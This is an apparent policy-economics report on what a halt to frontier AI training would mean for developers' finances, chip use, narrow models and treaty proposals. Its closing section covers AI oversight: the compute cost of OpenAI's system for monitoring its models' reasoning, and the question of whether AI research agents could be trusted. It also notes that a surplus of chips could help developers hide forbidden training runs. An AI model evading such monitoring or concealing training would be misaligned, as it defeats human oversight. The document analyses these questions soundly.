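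Conversion may become harder as chipmakers design more chips for only one of the two jobs. Amazon has sold separate Inferentia and Trainium chips for years, although customers also use Trainium for inference. Groq's inference chips keep the model in very fast on-chip memory. In 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, which is designed for processing long prompts. Training chips can usually run models too, though at a higher cost than inference chips, but some inference chips are nearly useless for training large models.

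Clusters used for RL are the easiest to convert to inference. The RL machines that run the model already have inference software and need little contact with one another, so the developer mainly has to load a released model and send it customers' requests. The machines that adjust the model after each round are more like a cluster for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In pretraining, thousands of chips work on one calculation and have to stay in step. A halt that idled mostly RL machines would therefore waste less equipment than one that idled the same number of pretraining machines.

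### Evidence that customers want more compute

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it has consistently worked in conditions where "customer demand exceeds available compute". This deserves some weight, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. But it refers to demand at the prices Anthropic chose, so it is weak evidence of how much customers would buy if capacity tripled.

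Chip rents rose for most of 2026. The Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites figures from the price tracker Silicon Data showing that an H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 in August. The newer B200 went from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. Another tracker, Ornn, found increases by October of 120 percent for the B200, 160 percent for the H200 and 35 percent for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The two extra months hardly explain Ornn's much larger increase for the B200, so the trackers are probably measuring different contracts.

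In Ornn's figures, rent rose far more for the H200 than for the H100, which may reflect demand for inference. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, which is what inference needs most. But buyers also use H200s for training, and all these rents, like cloud revenue, partly reflect training demand that would disappear in a halt.

In China, some renters could not get chips within their budgets. In September, one offered 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server, well above the market rate, and found none, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*. A leading Chinese AI app made free users wait a week after they reached their limit and had not opened subscriptions to new users, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again*. OpenAI and Anthropic have also adjusted their usage limits.

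The chip rental market weakened in November. Ornn recorded an 8.8 percent fall in the hourly rent of a B200 between November 8 and 24. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, an executive at an inference company said that rents on multi-year leases for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30 to 40 percent within weeks, and Eugene Cheah of Featherless AI signed leases at up to 20 percent below October's average. At an event for trading chip contracts, 59 percent of participants wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy.

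Some of the sellers were AI companies that had rented more than they needed. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reports that a well-known start-up was reselling compute, and that one broker had expected AI companies to rent out their clusters between training runs. This shows that converting machines is practical. It also means that in a halt, the big developers would be selling into a market where smaller ones were already trying to offload capacity. Still, the main rent indexes stayed fairly stable through the month, and Anthropic was taking spare capacity from SpaceX. World Journal suggests that compute may be badly distributed rather than too plentiful.

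### Evidence that spending is slowing

While rents rose, token prices fell. Businesses using Ramp, a corporate card company, paid 41 percent less per token in early September than in March, according to Roytburg's *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026). In July, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by about 80 percent and that of the mid-range Terra by 20 percent, but left the price of Sol, the strongest, unchanged, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). By the time of Google's Gemini 4, the cheap models from Anthropic and OpenAI both cost 10 cents per million input tokens, half of Luna's reduced price, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

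Customers responded by using more tokens without spending much more. Token spending on Ramp jumped 42 percent in July but grew only 1.5 percent across August and September and 1.65 percent in October, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian says the companies that use AI most are slowing their spending fastest because they now use a fairly cheap model for much of their work (Phillips, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, 2026).

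Some firms are also limiting who may use AI. MacCarthy and Klaus note that Goldman Sachs has prohibited non-engineers from using advanced AI tools, partly because of the cost. Other companies send simple tasks to open-weight models and save more expensive models for hard problems.

Ramp's data cover only its own customers, and the developers' own figures look much better. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter was almost 50 percent above its pace in the second. OpenAI said its annualized revenue grew more than 70 percent in the third quarter. Growth at both companies could slow, since about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use, which customers can reduce at any time.

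A more practical problem is that businesses use AI much less on Sundays. In Ramp's data, Sunday accounted for 6.3 percent of the week's tokens in the third quarter of 2026, down from 9.8 percent in late 2025. If businesses used AI equally every day, the share would be 14.3 percent. AI agents working around the clock would have raised Sunday's share. For now, if a developer moved its training machines to business customers, many of the machines would sit idle at night and on Sundays.

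### How much revenue the extra capacity could earn

Serving customers took 27 percent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, and training, research and internal use took 66 percent. If all of that 66 percent moved to serving customers, their share would rise to 93 percent, or 3.4 times as much compute.

To sell 3.4 times as much, Anthropic would probably have to cut its prices. The revenue it would earn depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If e is the same at every price, the quantity customers buy is

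Q = A × p^(−e)

where p is the price and A is a constant. Solving for the price gives p = (Q/A)^(−1/e), so revenue, p × Q, is proportional to Q^(1−1/e). When the quantity rises 3.4 times, revenue changes by a factor of

3.4^(1−1/e)

If e is 2, the exponent is one half and revenue almost doubles. If e is 1, the exponent is zero, so the price cut exactly cancels the extra sales. If e is below 1, the company earns less even though it sells more than three times as many tokens.

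The last column of the table adds unmet demand by assuming that customers would buy 50 percent more at today's price if Anthropic had the capacity. The company could then sell the first part of the new capacity without cutting its price. The 50 percent is only an illustration, because nobody has published the actual size of the unmet demand.

| Elasticity | Price change needed | Revenue with no unmet demand | Revenue with 50 percent unmet demand |
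|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −46 percent | 1.9 times today's | 2.3 times |
| 1.1 | −67 percent | 1.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 | −71 percent | unchanged | 1.5 times |
| 0.7 | −83 percent | 0.6 times | about 1.05 times |

The price changes assume no unmet demand. Applying the third column to Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion a year gives a range from about $126 billion if e is 2 to $40 billion if e is 0.7. The earlier estimate put the company's costs after the first year of a halt at about $134 billion a year, so it would come close to breaking even at the top of that range and would burn through its cash much faster at the bottom.

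The 3.4-fold increase is an upper limit for the compute Anthropic had in that half-year, because some internal use would continue and converted machines would do less work than machines set up for inference. If they did 70 percent as much, capacity would rise to only 2.7 times its earlier level. A halt on just the largest training runs would free about 7 percent of Anthropic's compute and raise capacity by about a quarter. Even with an elasticity of 0.7, revenue would then fall by only about 9 percent. Chips that arrive during the halt would add more capacity.

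### What studies of prices have found

Demirer and colleagues estimated elasticity with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can use hundreds of models. Several companies often serve the same open-weight model at different prices, so the researchers could compare how many tokens of that model each company sold. In their preferred estimate, a 1 percent lower price was associated with 1.11 percent more tokens sold.

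That figure is too high to apply to a halt, because it includes customers who switched from one company to another. If every company cut its prices together, none would win customers from the others this way, and Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity of the whole market to be substantially smaller. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheap providers automatically, which may make customers look more sensitive to prices than they are. But the estimate measures day-to-day reactions, and the long-run figure could be much higher because businesses can redesign their work around cheap AI over several years.

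Other estimates from the same marketplace are similar. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, the newsletter writer whoisnnamdi found an elasticity of almost exactly one. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, describes overall demand as inelastic, although some very cheap models attracted so many new uses that total consumption rose.

A discount in the summer of 2026 worked almost like an experiment. From July 30 to August 14, Terra cost 60 percent less on OpenRouter than before and Luna 90 percent less, after a few days of a smaller discount. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Terra rose to 5.6 times its earlier level and that of Luna to 13.8 times. Those figures imply that spending on Terra more than doubled (5.6 × 0.4 ≈ 2.2) and spending on Luna rose by about 40 percent, with price elasticities of demand of about 1.9 and 1.1. Use of Sol, which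 had no discount at that point, rose only 11 percent.

But both models were less than three weeks old when the discount began, so their use might have grown anyway. More importantly, about three-quarters of the share they gained came from other developers. In a general halt, all the large developers would have spare machines and reasons to offer discounts, but they could not all gain share from one another.

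Ramp's October figures give a rough check across a broader group of businesses. Freedom Bunker reports that the average price of a million tokens fell 21 percent as spending rose 1.65 percent. If both changes cover the same month, the number of tokens rose by about 29 percent, which implies an elasticity of about 1.07. More firms were also adopting AI, which would have raised token use somewhat even without a price cut, so the true elasticity is probably lower.

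These estimates suggest that elasticity for the whole market would most plausibly be slightly below one in the first months of a halt. Revenue would then stay about flat or fall somewhat, apart from whatever developers earned from unmet demand. The Jevons paradox, in which cheaper use of a resource raises total spending on it, may well apply over a longer period, but borrowers would still owe interest every quarter.

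### Why a developer would sell the tokens anyway

Even with an elasticity below one, Anthropic would rather sell tokens than switch its machines off, because it has to pay for most of them in any case. In the first half of 2026, it earned about $6.80 for each dollar of compute it used to serve customers. If it moved all its machines to inference, that would fall to about $2 with an elasticity of 1, or to about $1.20, before partners' fees, with an elasticity of 0.7.

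A monopolist might hold some machines back, because each extra sale lowers the price of everything else it sells. Competing developers have less reason to, since a price cut by one takes revenue mostly from the others. They would probably all keep selling, and the industry could earn less than before.

Moving compute to inference can therefore reduce the incentive to restart training while leaving the industry short of money. In the formula T − B, B is what an owner can earn from its own machines at the new, lower price. B could be a decent sum even if total revenue had not risen. But lenders to a weak company look at total revenue, so full data centers might not reassure them.

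The price of a token would matter less to a cloud company that rents out machines at a fixed rate, though the company still depends on its tenants being able to pay. Phillips points out that developers already faced rising rents and falling token prices in 2026. A halt would probably bring rents down too, which would help a developer whose leases were about to expire. But most of Anthropic's large contracts run for years, so it would keep paying the old rates.

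### Would demand grow if models stopped improving?

Growing demand could eventually absorb the excess capacity. If demand doubled every year at constant prices, it would fill 3.4 times today's capacity in about 21 months. At 50 percent growth a year it would take about three years, and at 20 percent nearly seven. New chips arriving under existing contracts would lengthen these periods.

Past releases suggest that growth does not depend on any particular new model. Demirer and colleagues marked major releases on a chart of total OpenRouter use in 2025 and found no unusual jump after them, with one exception. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, so Anthropic had mostly moved existing customers to a better product.

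Most customers were also using models well below the frontier. In December 2025, nine-tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or less on an index of ability, while the best models scored above 0.7. Customers with simple tasks, such as translation, could keep finding new uses for existing models for years.

There is still good reason to expect demand to grow more slowly during a halt. No single model release moved total demand much, but its steady growth may have depended on all the releases together. The median token came from a model scoring 0.3 in January 2025 and 0.44 by the end of the year, so customers moved to better models as they became affordable. A bank waiting for an agent reliable enough to handle complaints may buy nothing until one exists, however cheap today's models get. OpenAI has told investors it expects revenue to triple to $105 billion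 in 2027, and that forecast presumably assumes better models.

A frontier model would keep its value longer in a halt, but would still lose some of it. Models aged very quickly in the 2025 market. None of the ten most popular on OpenRouter in December had existed in February. In a general halt, the best existing model would stay the best, but developers could legally improve weaker models until they matched it.

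Open-weight models would put particular pressure on prices. In December 2025, they cost about 87 percent less than closed models of similar measured ability but had only about a quarter of the use on OpenRouter. Some customers evidently pay for reliability, support or abilities that tests don't measure. Developers have also charged more for their newest models. Anthropic priced Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 5, according to Tunguz's *There's not enough AI*. If open-weight models matched the frozen frontier after a year or two, developers would struggle to keep charging that premium.

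Compared with pausing alone, joining a general halt would help a developer's margins in one way and hurt them in another. A company that paused alone would lose customers, but token prices might hardly change, because its competitors would still need their machines for training. In a general halt it would keep more customers, but prices could fall because every developer would be trying to sell spare capacity at the same time. The general halt still looks safer for revenue, because customers who stay at a lower price may buy more later.

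### The case for shifting to inference, from two people who doubt it

MacCarthy and Klaus argue that developers should spend less on training even without a halt. They think existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses, and they cite reports that spending on Fable 5 had leveled off at about 11 percent of revenue from Anthropic's tools. They see OpenAI and Anthropic as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, each paying enormous sums for a small lead because the other is doing the same. They expect voters' resistance to data centers to make compute scarcer and further training more expensive. Developers could then use their machines for inference, "which is where the revenue is in any case".

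They also say this might not work as a business strategy. Companies are becoming more careful with AI, and the gains so far are modest. The Bank of England estimated in November 2026 that AI had added about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth since early 2024.

Their doubt follows partly from their own argument. If today's models are good enough for most businesses, those businesses don't need better ones and would remain customers during a halt. But a model slightly below the frontier is probably good enough for them too, and costs much less, so prices would stay low.

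Their case, like Saperstein's optimism about slower spending, applies better to a halt that companies had time to prepare for than to a sudden one. A sudden halt would make compute more plentiful for a time.

### Compute overhang

If the shift to inference succeeded, companies would keep buying chips during the halt. Those chips would create a compute overhang, a stock of hardware that developers could use for training as soon as the halt ended. During the halt, the extra chips would also make it easier to hide a forbidden training run among ordinary work.

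The earlier example of 100 chips, 30 of them used for frontier training, shows how large the overhang could be. Suppose all 100 serve customers during a two-year halt.

| | Chips after two years | Frontier training at the old 30 percent share | Frontier training if it takes every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt, stock doubles each year | 400 | 120 | 400 |
| Halt, stock grows 20 percent a year | 144 | 43 | 144 |
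| Halt, stock still doubles each year | 400 | 120 | 400 |

In the second row, training would resume with 43 chips, about 1.4 times the 30 it had before the halt. Developers willing to abandon their customers could train on nearly five times as many chips as before. In the third row, where inference has fully replaced training as a reason to buy chips, developers could quadruple their training compute at once by returning to the pre-halt split between training and inference. Moving compute to inference therefore increases the overhang most when it best relieves the pressure to end the halt.

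Critics conclude that a pause would be counterproductive. In 2023 OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that reaching very capable AI sooner would probably make the later transition slower, because there would be less compute overhang. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), by Nora Belrose, makes a related argument. On this view, gradual progress lets people find each model's faults before the next one arrives. After a halt, developers might skip several steps in a few months, and society would have no experience with the models in between.

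The table supports part of this argument. The jump after a halt could be sudden, but developers would have no more compute than they would have had without a halt, and in the second row they would have far less. They would also have less time to use that compute, since a large training run takes months and researchers usually have to fix problems that appear only at the new scale. So a halt could make progress faster after it ends and still delay any given level of ability. This reply could be weaker if researchers were free to develop better algorithms on small models during the halt.

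In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for other technologies in which progress had stopped and then caught up with its old trend, and found no clear example. That is some reason to doubt that AI would fully catch up after a halt. But few technologies have had their main input accumulate during an interruption and remain ready for immediate use.

The disagreement is largely about how researchers learn to make AI safe. If they learn mostly by studying each slightly stronger model, a halt wastes time and makes the next step more dangerous. But a two-year delay could be worthwhile, even if development is faster afterward, if researchers can make progress on existing models or if people need time to write rules and build secure data centers.

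Governments could also reduce the jump by ending a halt in stages, for instance by letting the largest permitted training run double once a year. The hardwired pause would go further by allowing only chips that are impractical for training, so that chips bought for inference would add little to the overhang.

Without such limits, the overhang would gradually strengthen the pressure to end a halt. Each new chip raises T, because a company that restarted training could build a stronger model than it could have a year earlier. To keep the pressure from growing, inference demand would have to raise B just as fast. If revenue from old models leveled off while the stock of chips kept growing, T − B would widen, and a company with little reason to break the halt in its first year could be tempted to do so by the third.

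## Could narrow models and safety work use the compute?

During a halt, companies could still train narrow models, which work in a single field such as protein structure or weather and lack general abilities. Machines used for this would not add to the glut of capacity for chatbots and agents. But narrow models would relieve the financial pressure only if they needed a lot of compute and customers paid well for it.

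### How much compute narrow models need

Developers measure training compute in operations, such as one addition or multiplication. Biohub's *ESM3* describes a protein model that took more than 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) to train, which its developers believed was a record for biology. Evo 2, the Arc Institute's 2025 DNA model, took about twice as many. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per letter, so the total is 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24.

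In other fields, some developers publish only which chips they used and for how long, which is enough to calculate an upper limit on training compute. Google DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast on 32 chips for about four weeks. Each chip can perform at most 275 trillion operations a second, so training took at most about 2 × 10^22 operations. The real figure is lower, since chips usually run at a third to a half of their top speed during training. The limits in the table for video, robotics and driving come from the same calculation.

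For the frontier, the table uses Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025.

| Field | Model | Operations in training | Orders of magnitude below Grok 4 | Runs that would equal Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | – | 1 |
| Video | Cosmos, a family of models (Nvidia, 2025) | at most 8 × 10^25 | about 1 | at least 6 |
| Biology | Evo 2 (Arc Institute, 2025) | 2.2 × 10^24 | more than 2 | about 230 |
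| Robotics | GR00T N1 (Nvidia, 2025) | at most 2 × 10^23 | more than 3 | about 2,800 or more |
| Driving | GAIA-1 (Wayve, 2023) | at most 4 × 10^22 | about 4 | about 12,000 or more |
| Weather | GraphCast (Google DeepMind, 2023) | at most 2 × 10^22 | more than 4 | about 23,000 or more |

The table's figure for driving is probably far too low for the field today, because Tesla and Waymo do not publish figures for the models in their cars. Frontier models have also advanced since Grok 4. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for earlier years, training a leading model in mid-2026 would take about as much compute as a thousand training runs of Evo 2.

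Training Evo 2 would cost about $4.6 million at the August 2026 rent of $3 an hour for an H100, assuming the chips run at 40 percent of top speed. Anthropic spent up to $70 million a day on training, research and internal use in the third quarter, enough for 15 such runs every day.

*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov) describes a collection of more than 360 biology models. Anthropic could train that many models of Evo 2's size in about three and a half weeks. If experiments for each model took another nine times its training compute, the work would occupy that one developer's machines for eight months.

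Running the finished models also takes little compute. In 2022, researchers at Meta predicted the structures of 617 million proteins in two weeks on about 2,000 chips. Even at the rental price of H100s, that would cost about $2 million, which is what Anthropic spends on research in 41 minutes.

### Which fields could grow

Biology could use more compute than it does. Alex Rives and his colleagues found that protein models improve predictably with more compute, according to Latent Space's *ESM*. But Villalobos and Atanasov found that biology models grew quickly from 2017 to 2021 and much more slowly after that. The newest protein language model from Rives's team has 6 billion parameters, compared with 98 billion for the largest ESM3. Specialized models such as AlphaFold, which predict particular properties, use about a tenth as much training compute as the largest protein language models,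 according to Epoch AI.

Weather models have less room to grow. Most of the leading ones are trained on the same reconstruction of past weather, which goes back to 1940, and more compute can't supply observations missing from the historical record.

Video, driving and robotics are better candidates because cameras keep producing new data. Tesla told investors in 2025 that its training capacity equaled about 80,000 H100s, which would rent for almost $6 million a day. A dozen companies each using that much compute could take over all of Anthropic's research machines. But their demand would have to be in addition to today's, and OpenAI, Google and xAI would have idle machines too.

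### Who would pay

A chip can be in use without earning anything. Suppose the owner of the $50 billion site from the earlier example lent it to university scientists for free, and they used every machine. The owner would pay about $0.7 million a day more for electricity than if the site stood idle, so B, the value of the best permitted use, would be slightly below zero. Restarting training would then gain the owner nearly $37 million a day, compared with $36 million if the site were idle. To cover its full economic cost, the site would have to bring in about $32 million a day.

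Drug companies could afford that. They spend very roughly $300 billion a year on research, but much of it pays for clinical trials, which a better protein model does little to shorten. In 2025 Eli Lilly announced a supercomputer with 1,016 of Nvidia's newest chips and called it the most powerful that any drug company owned. At the August rent for a slightly older chip, the B200, a machine that size would cost about $140,000 a day to rent, and 500 of them would match Anthropic's research bill. A new drug also takes ten years or more to reach patients, longer than the five years a chip lasts. The chips' owner would therefore need payment up front from investors willing to wait.

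Driverless vehicles earn money sooner. Waymo said in early 2026 that it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week. If the average fare is $20, that is about $420 million a year, or what Anthropic spends on research compute in six days. Waymo also has to pay for its cars out of that revenue. Driverless taxis could become a far bigger business, but each car runs its model on its own computer, so even a huge fleet would need data centers mainly for training and simulation. The same is true of many robots.

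Public science has a smaller budget than frontier AI research. The US National Science Foundation spends about $9 billion a year in total, while Anthropic's research compute would cost about $26 billion a year at its third-quarter rate of spending. Governments could pay more, but then taxpayers would be supporting the data centers.

Video models look the most promising for data center owners, because advertisers, film studios and ordinary users pay for them, and the models run in data centers after training. They are also among the hardest to fit into a halt, because a large video model may not be narrow.

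### What three proposals would allow

Several proposals for stopping general AI would permit narrow systems, but they set very different limits.

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, proposes capping the compute behind any AI output at 10^27 operations. He would also cap the speed of a running system at 10^20 operations a second, about what 100,000 H100s can do. Below the caps, he would use liability to steer developers away from systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. A self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, would face no extra liability.

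Aguirre's caps would have left room for a model twice the size of Grok 4. But they apply to outputs as well as training, so a developer could not sell answers from a model that exceeded them. If the strongest models of 2026 took 2 × 10^27 operations to train, his starting cap would force developers to stop selling them and lose revenue that a frontier training halt would let them keep. Keep the Future Human's *Example implementation of a gate closure* would let an agency raise the cap if that proved safe, or lower it as algorithms improved.

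*Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, proposes that owners keep their data centers but that the chips contain locks. A regulator could then license a set amount of computation and switch a model off by not renewing the license. Aguirre expects an "enormous AI and AI hardware industry" to survive. This is plausible mainly because he would also allow fairly strong general models. Narrow models alone would not support an industry of today's size.

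*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. One of its rules forbids AIs from improving other AIs. A ControlAI policy brief would let a safety board set the licensing thresholds and order models shut down. *Taking control* (2023), an earlier paper by the group's Andrea Miotti, called for a global cap on training compute.

The rule against AIs improving AIs could hinder narrow models too. For example, Anthropic's engineers could not use Claude to write the code for a protein model. ControlAI tried to limit the rule to "found systems", meaning programs produced by mathematical optimization rather than written by people. A reader of the plan pointed out that this describes nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. Another reader worried that companies would be slow to shut down their own models because doing so would cost them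 money. This reader suggested giving regulators the power to shut models down and letting companies sue for damages if a shutdown was unnecessary.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest limits, in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. It would also cap further training of an existing model at 10^23 operations. ESM3 and Evo 2 would both have needed an exemption. The treaty's technical body could grant one for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other work it considered safe.

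| | Keep the Future Human | A Narrow Path and ControlAI's brief | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers could build | Systems that are weak, narrow or passive; general models below the caps | Licensed systems that do not improve other AIs | Small models, and larger ones for approved uses |
| Compute limit | 10^27 operations behind any output; 10^20 a second | A safety board would set it | 10^24 for new models; 10^23 for further training of old ones |
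| Existing data centers | Stay with their owners, with locks on the chips | A regulator could order models shut down | Large ones stay in private hands under inspection and may run old models |

Under the MIRI draft, owners would have 120 days to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Some owners of small clusters would have to move them into larger data centers and use them remotely. If inspectors could not tell what the machines were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US could centralize chips through eminent domain, and it would then have to compensate the owners.

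The treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, as its proponents acknowledge. But one of its strictest rules, a restriction on research into faster or more efficient AI chips, could help chip owners because existing chips would become obsolete more slowly. If the chips in the $50 billion site kept earning for ten years instead of five, they would lose $9.6 million of their value a day instead of $19.2 million. Chipmakers would lose sales, because the treaty would let its governing council limit yearly production to replacements and modest growth, and Nvidia has ordered parts for far more than that.

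### When is a model narrow?

ESM3 and Evo 2 are narrow models in the everyday sense, but Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* places them in the same "general-purpose" category as frontier language models because each can do many different tasks within biology.

Large models for video, robotics and code raise a harder problem, since they may acquire abilities outside their field. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind found that the video model Veo 3 could outline objects in a picture and solve simple mazes, though nobody had trained it for those tasks. Robot models are often built on general language models, as OpenVLA was on Meta's Llama 2. A code model is nominally narrow, but it can write the software that trains other AIs, which may be the most important ability to restrain during a halt.

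Officials could try to separate narrow models from frontier models by the amount of compute used to train them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that compute is easier to detect, restrict and measure than data or algorithms. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats compute as a trigger for closer attention to a model. But an operation count doesn't show what field a model is for, so a limit of 10^24 operations would have stopped the genomics model Evo 2 and allowed a small chatbot.

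Better algorithms also make any fixed limit weaker each year. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run at their limit of 10^24 operations would match Grok 4, which used about 500 times as much compute, after about five years and eight months (3^5.66 ≈ 500). This is why their treaty restricts research as well as training. Distillation from a larger model is another way around a limit, so Keep the Future Human proposes counting the compute of both models.

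Capability tests address people's fears more directly than compute limits do. The Future of Life Institute recommends sorting systems into risk tiers by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. Scher and colleagues would also rather limit abilities than compute, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so testers can find a forbidden ability only after the model has acquired it. Inspectors could test copies saved during training and stop the run early, as the MIRI draft allows, but a tester who asks the wrong questions can miss an ability that a user finds later.

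Restrictions on training data work best for models whose data is clearly narrow. A model trained only on temperatures, winds and pressures will not learn to write software. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a partial precedent. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that the order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^23 operations and primarily on biological sequences. The word "primarily" invites disputes about mixed datasets, and video is hard to classify as narrow data because it contains so much speech, text and footage of computer screens.

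Further training can also undo a restriction. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from Evo 2's training data, partly for safety. Other researchers then restored some of the missing ability by training the model on 110 human viruses.

A workable rule would probably combine these tests, applying a data rule to fields like weather and proteins and requiring case-by-case approval for the rest. But the fields that are easy to approve need the least compute. Video, robotics and code could use much more, but an inspector would have trouble certifying a large model in any of these fields as narrow.

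Permitting narrow training also makes the halt harder to verify. If a data center only ran finished models for customers, inspectors could require it to use network cables too slow for training. A data center that trained video models would need fast cables, so inspectors would have to examine its code and data to find out what kind of model it was training.

### Safety research and evaluation

Safety work has a stronger claim on idle compute than most narrow models, since making AI safer is the purpose of many proposed halts. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team, Superalignment, a fifth of the compute it had secured by then. It disbanded the team the following year, and Fortune reported that the team never received that much. A halt would make such a promise easier to keep, because the compute would no longer be needed for the next model.

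The number of researchers limits how much compute safety work could use. In 2025, Stephen McAleese counted about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety. If each used 100 H100s day and night, renting them would cost about $4.3 million a day, or 6 percent of Anthropic's research bill.

AI agents could remove that limit, because a researcher directing a thousand of them could use far more compute than one running every experiment herself. But Scher and colleagues doubt that early AIs capable of such work would be trustworthy, and ControlAI's proposed ban on AIs improving AIs might forbid using them this way.

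Officials would also have to decide what counts as safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, began partly as a safety method and later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell. A lab that spent a long halt on safety research might develop a much better training method in the process.

Evaluators and inspectors would need some compute of their own. The MIRI draft lets inspectors rerun a declared job to check that the owner described it truthfully. Repeating one job in a hundred would occupy about 1 percent of capacity. Governments might pay for this compute, but nobody else would have much reason to.

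### What monitoring costs

Monitoring could use more compute than any of this research. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI expanded the system that reads its models' step-by-step reasoning for signs of trouble. The company estimates that the system uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The system covers all Astra inference, as well as training and evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools.

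The 20 percent is a cost to OpenAI and brings in no revenue. A spokesperson said it reflects internal research and the company would not pass it on to customers. OpenAI has not said what share of its total compute it monitors, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of its machines do safety work.

Still, it allows a rough estimate for a halt. Suppose Anthropic moved all the compute it now uses for training, research and internal work to serving customers, and monitored every answer at the same 20 percent. Serving customers would take about 77 percent of its total compute and monitoring about 16 percent. Monitoring would take almost a quarter of the freed machines. This is probably too high, since many simple requests would not need such close monitoring.

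If every developer had to monitor this way, prices would fall less, because less capacity would reach the market. With a price elasticity of 0.7, Anthropic's revenue would drop from $68 billion a year to about $43 billion with monitoring, compared with $40 billion without it. But with an elasticity of 2, monitoring would cost it about $11 billion a year in lost sales. A developer that monitored alone would lose sales at either elasticity, because its rivals could sell the capacity it gave up.
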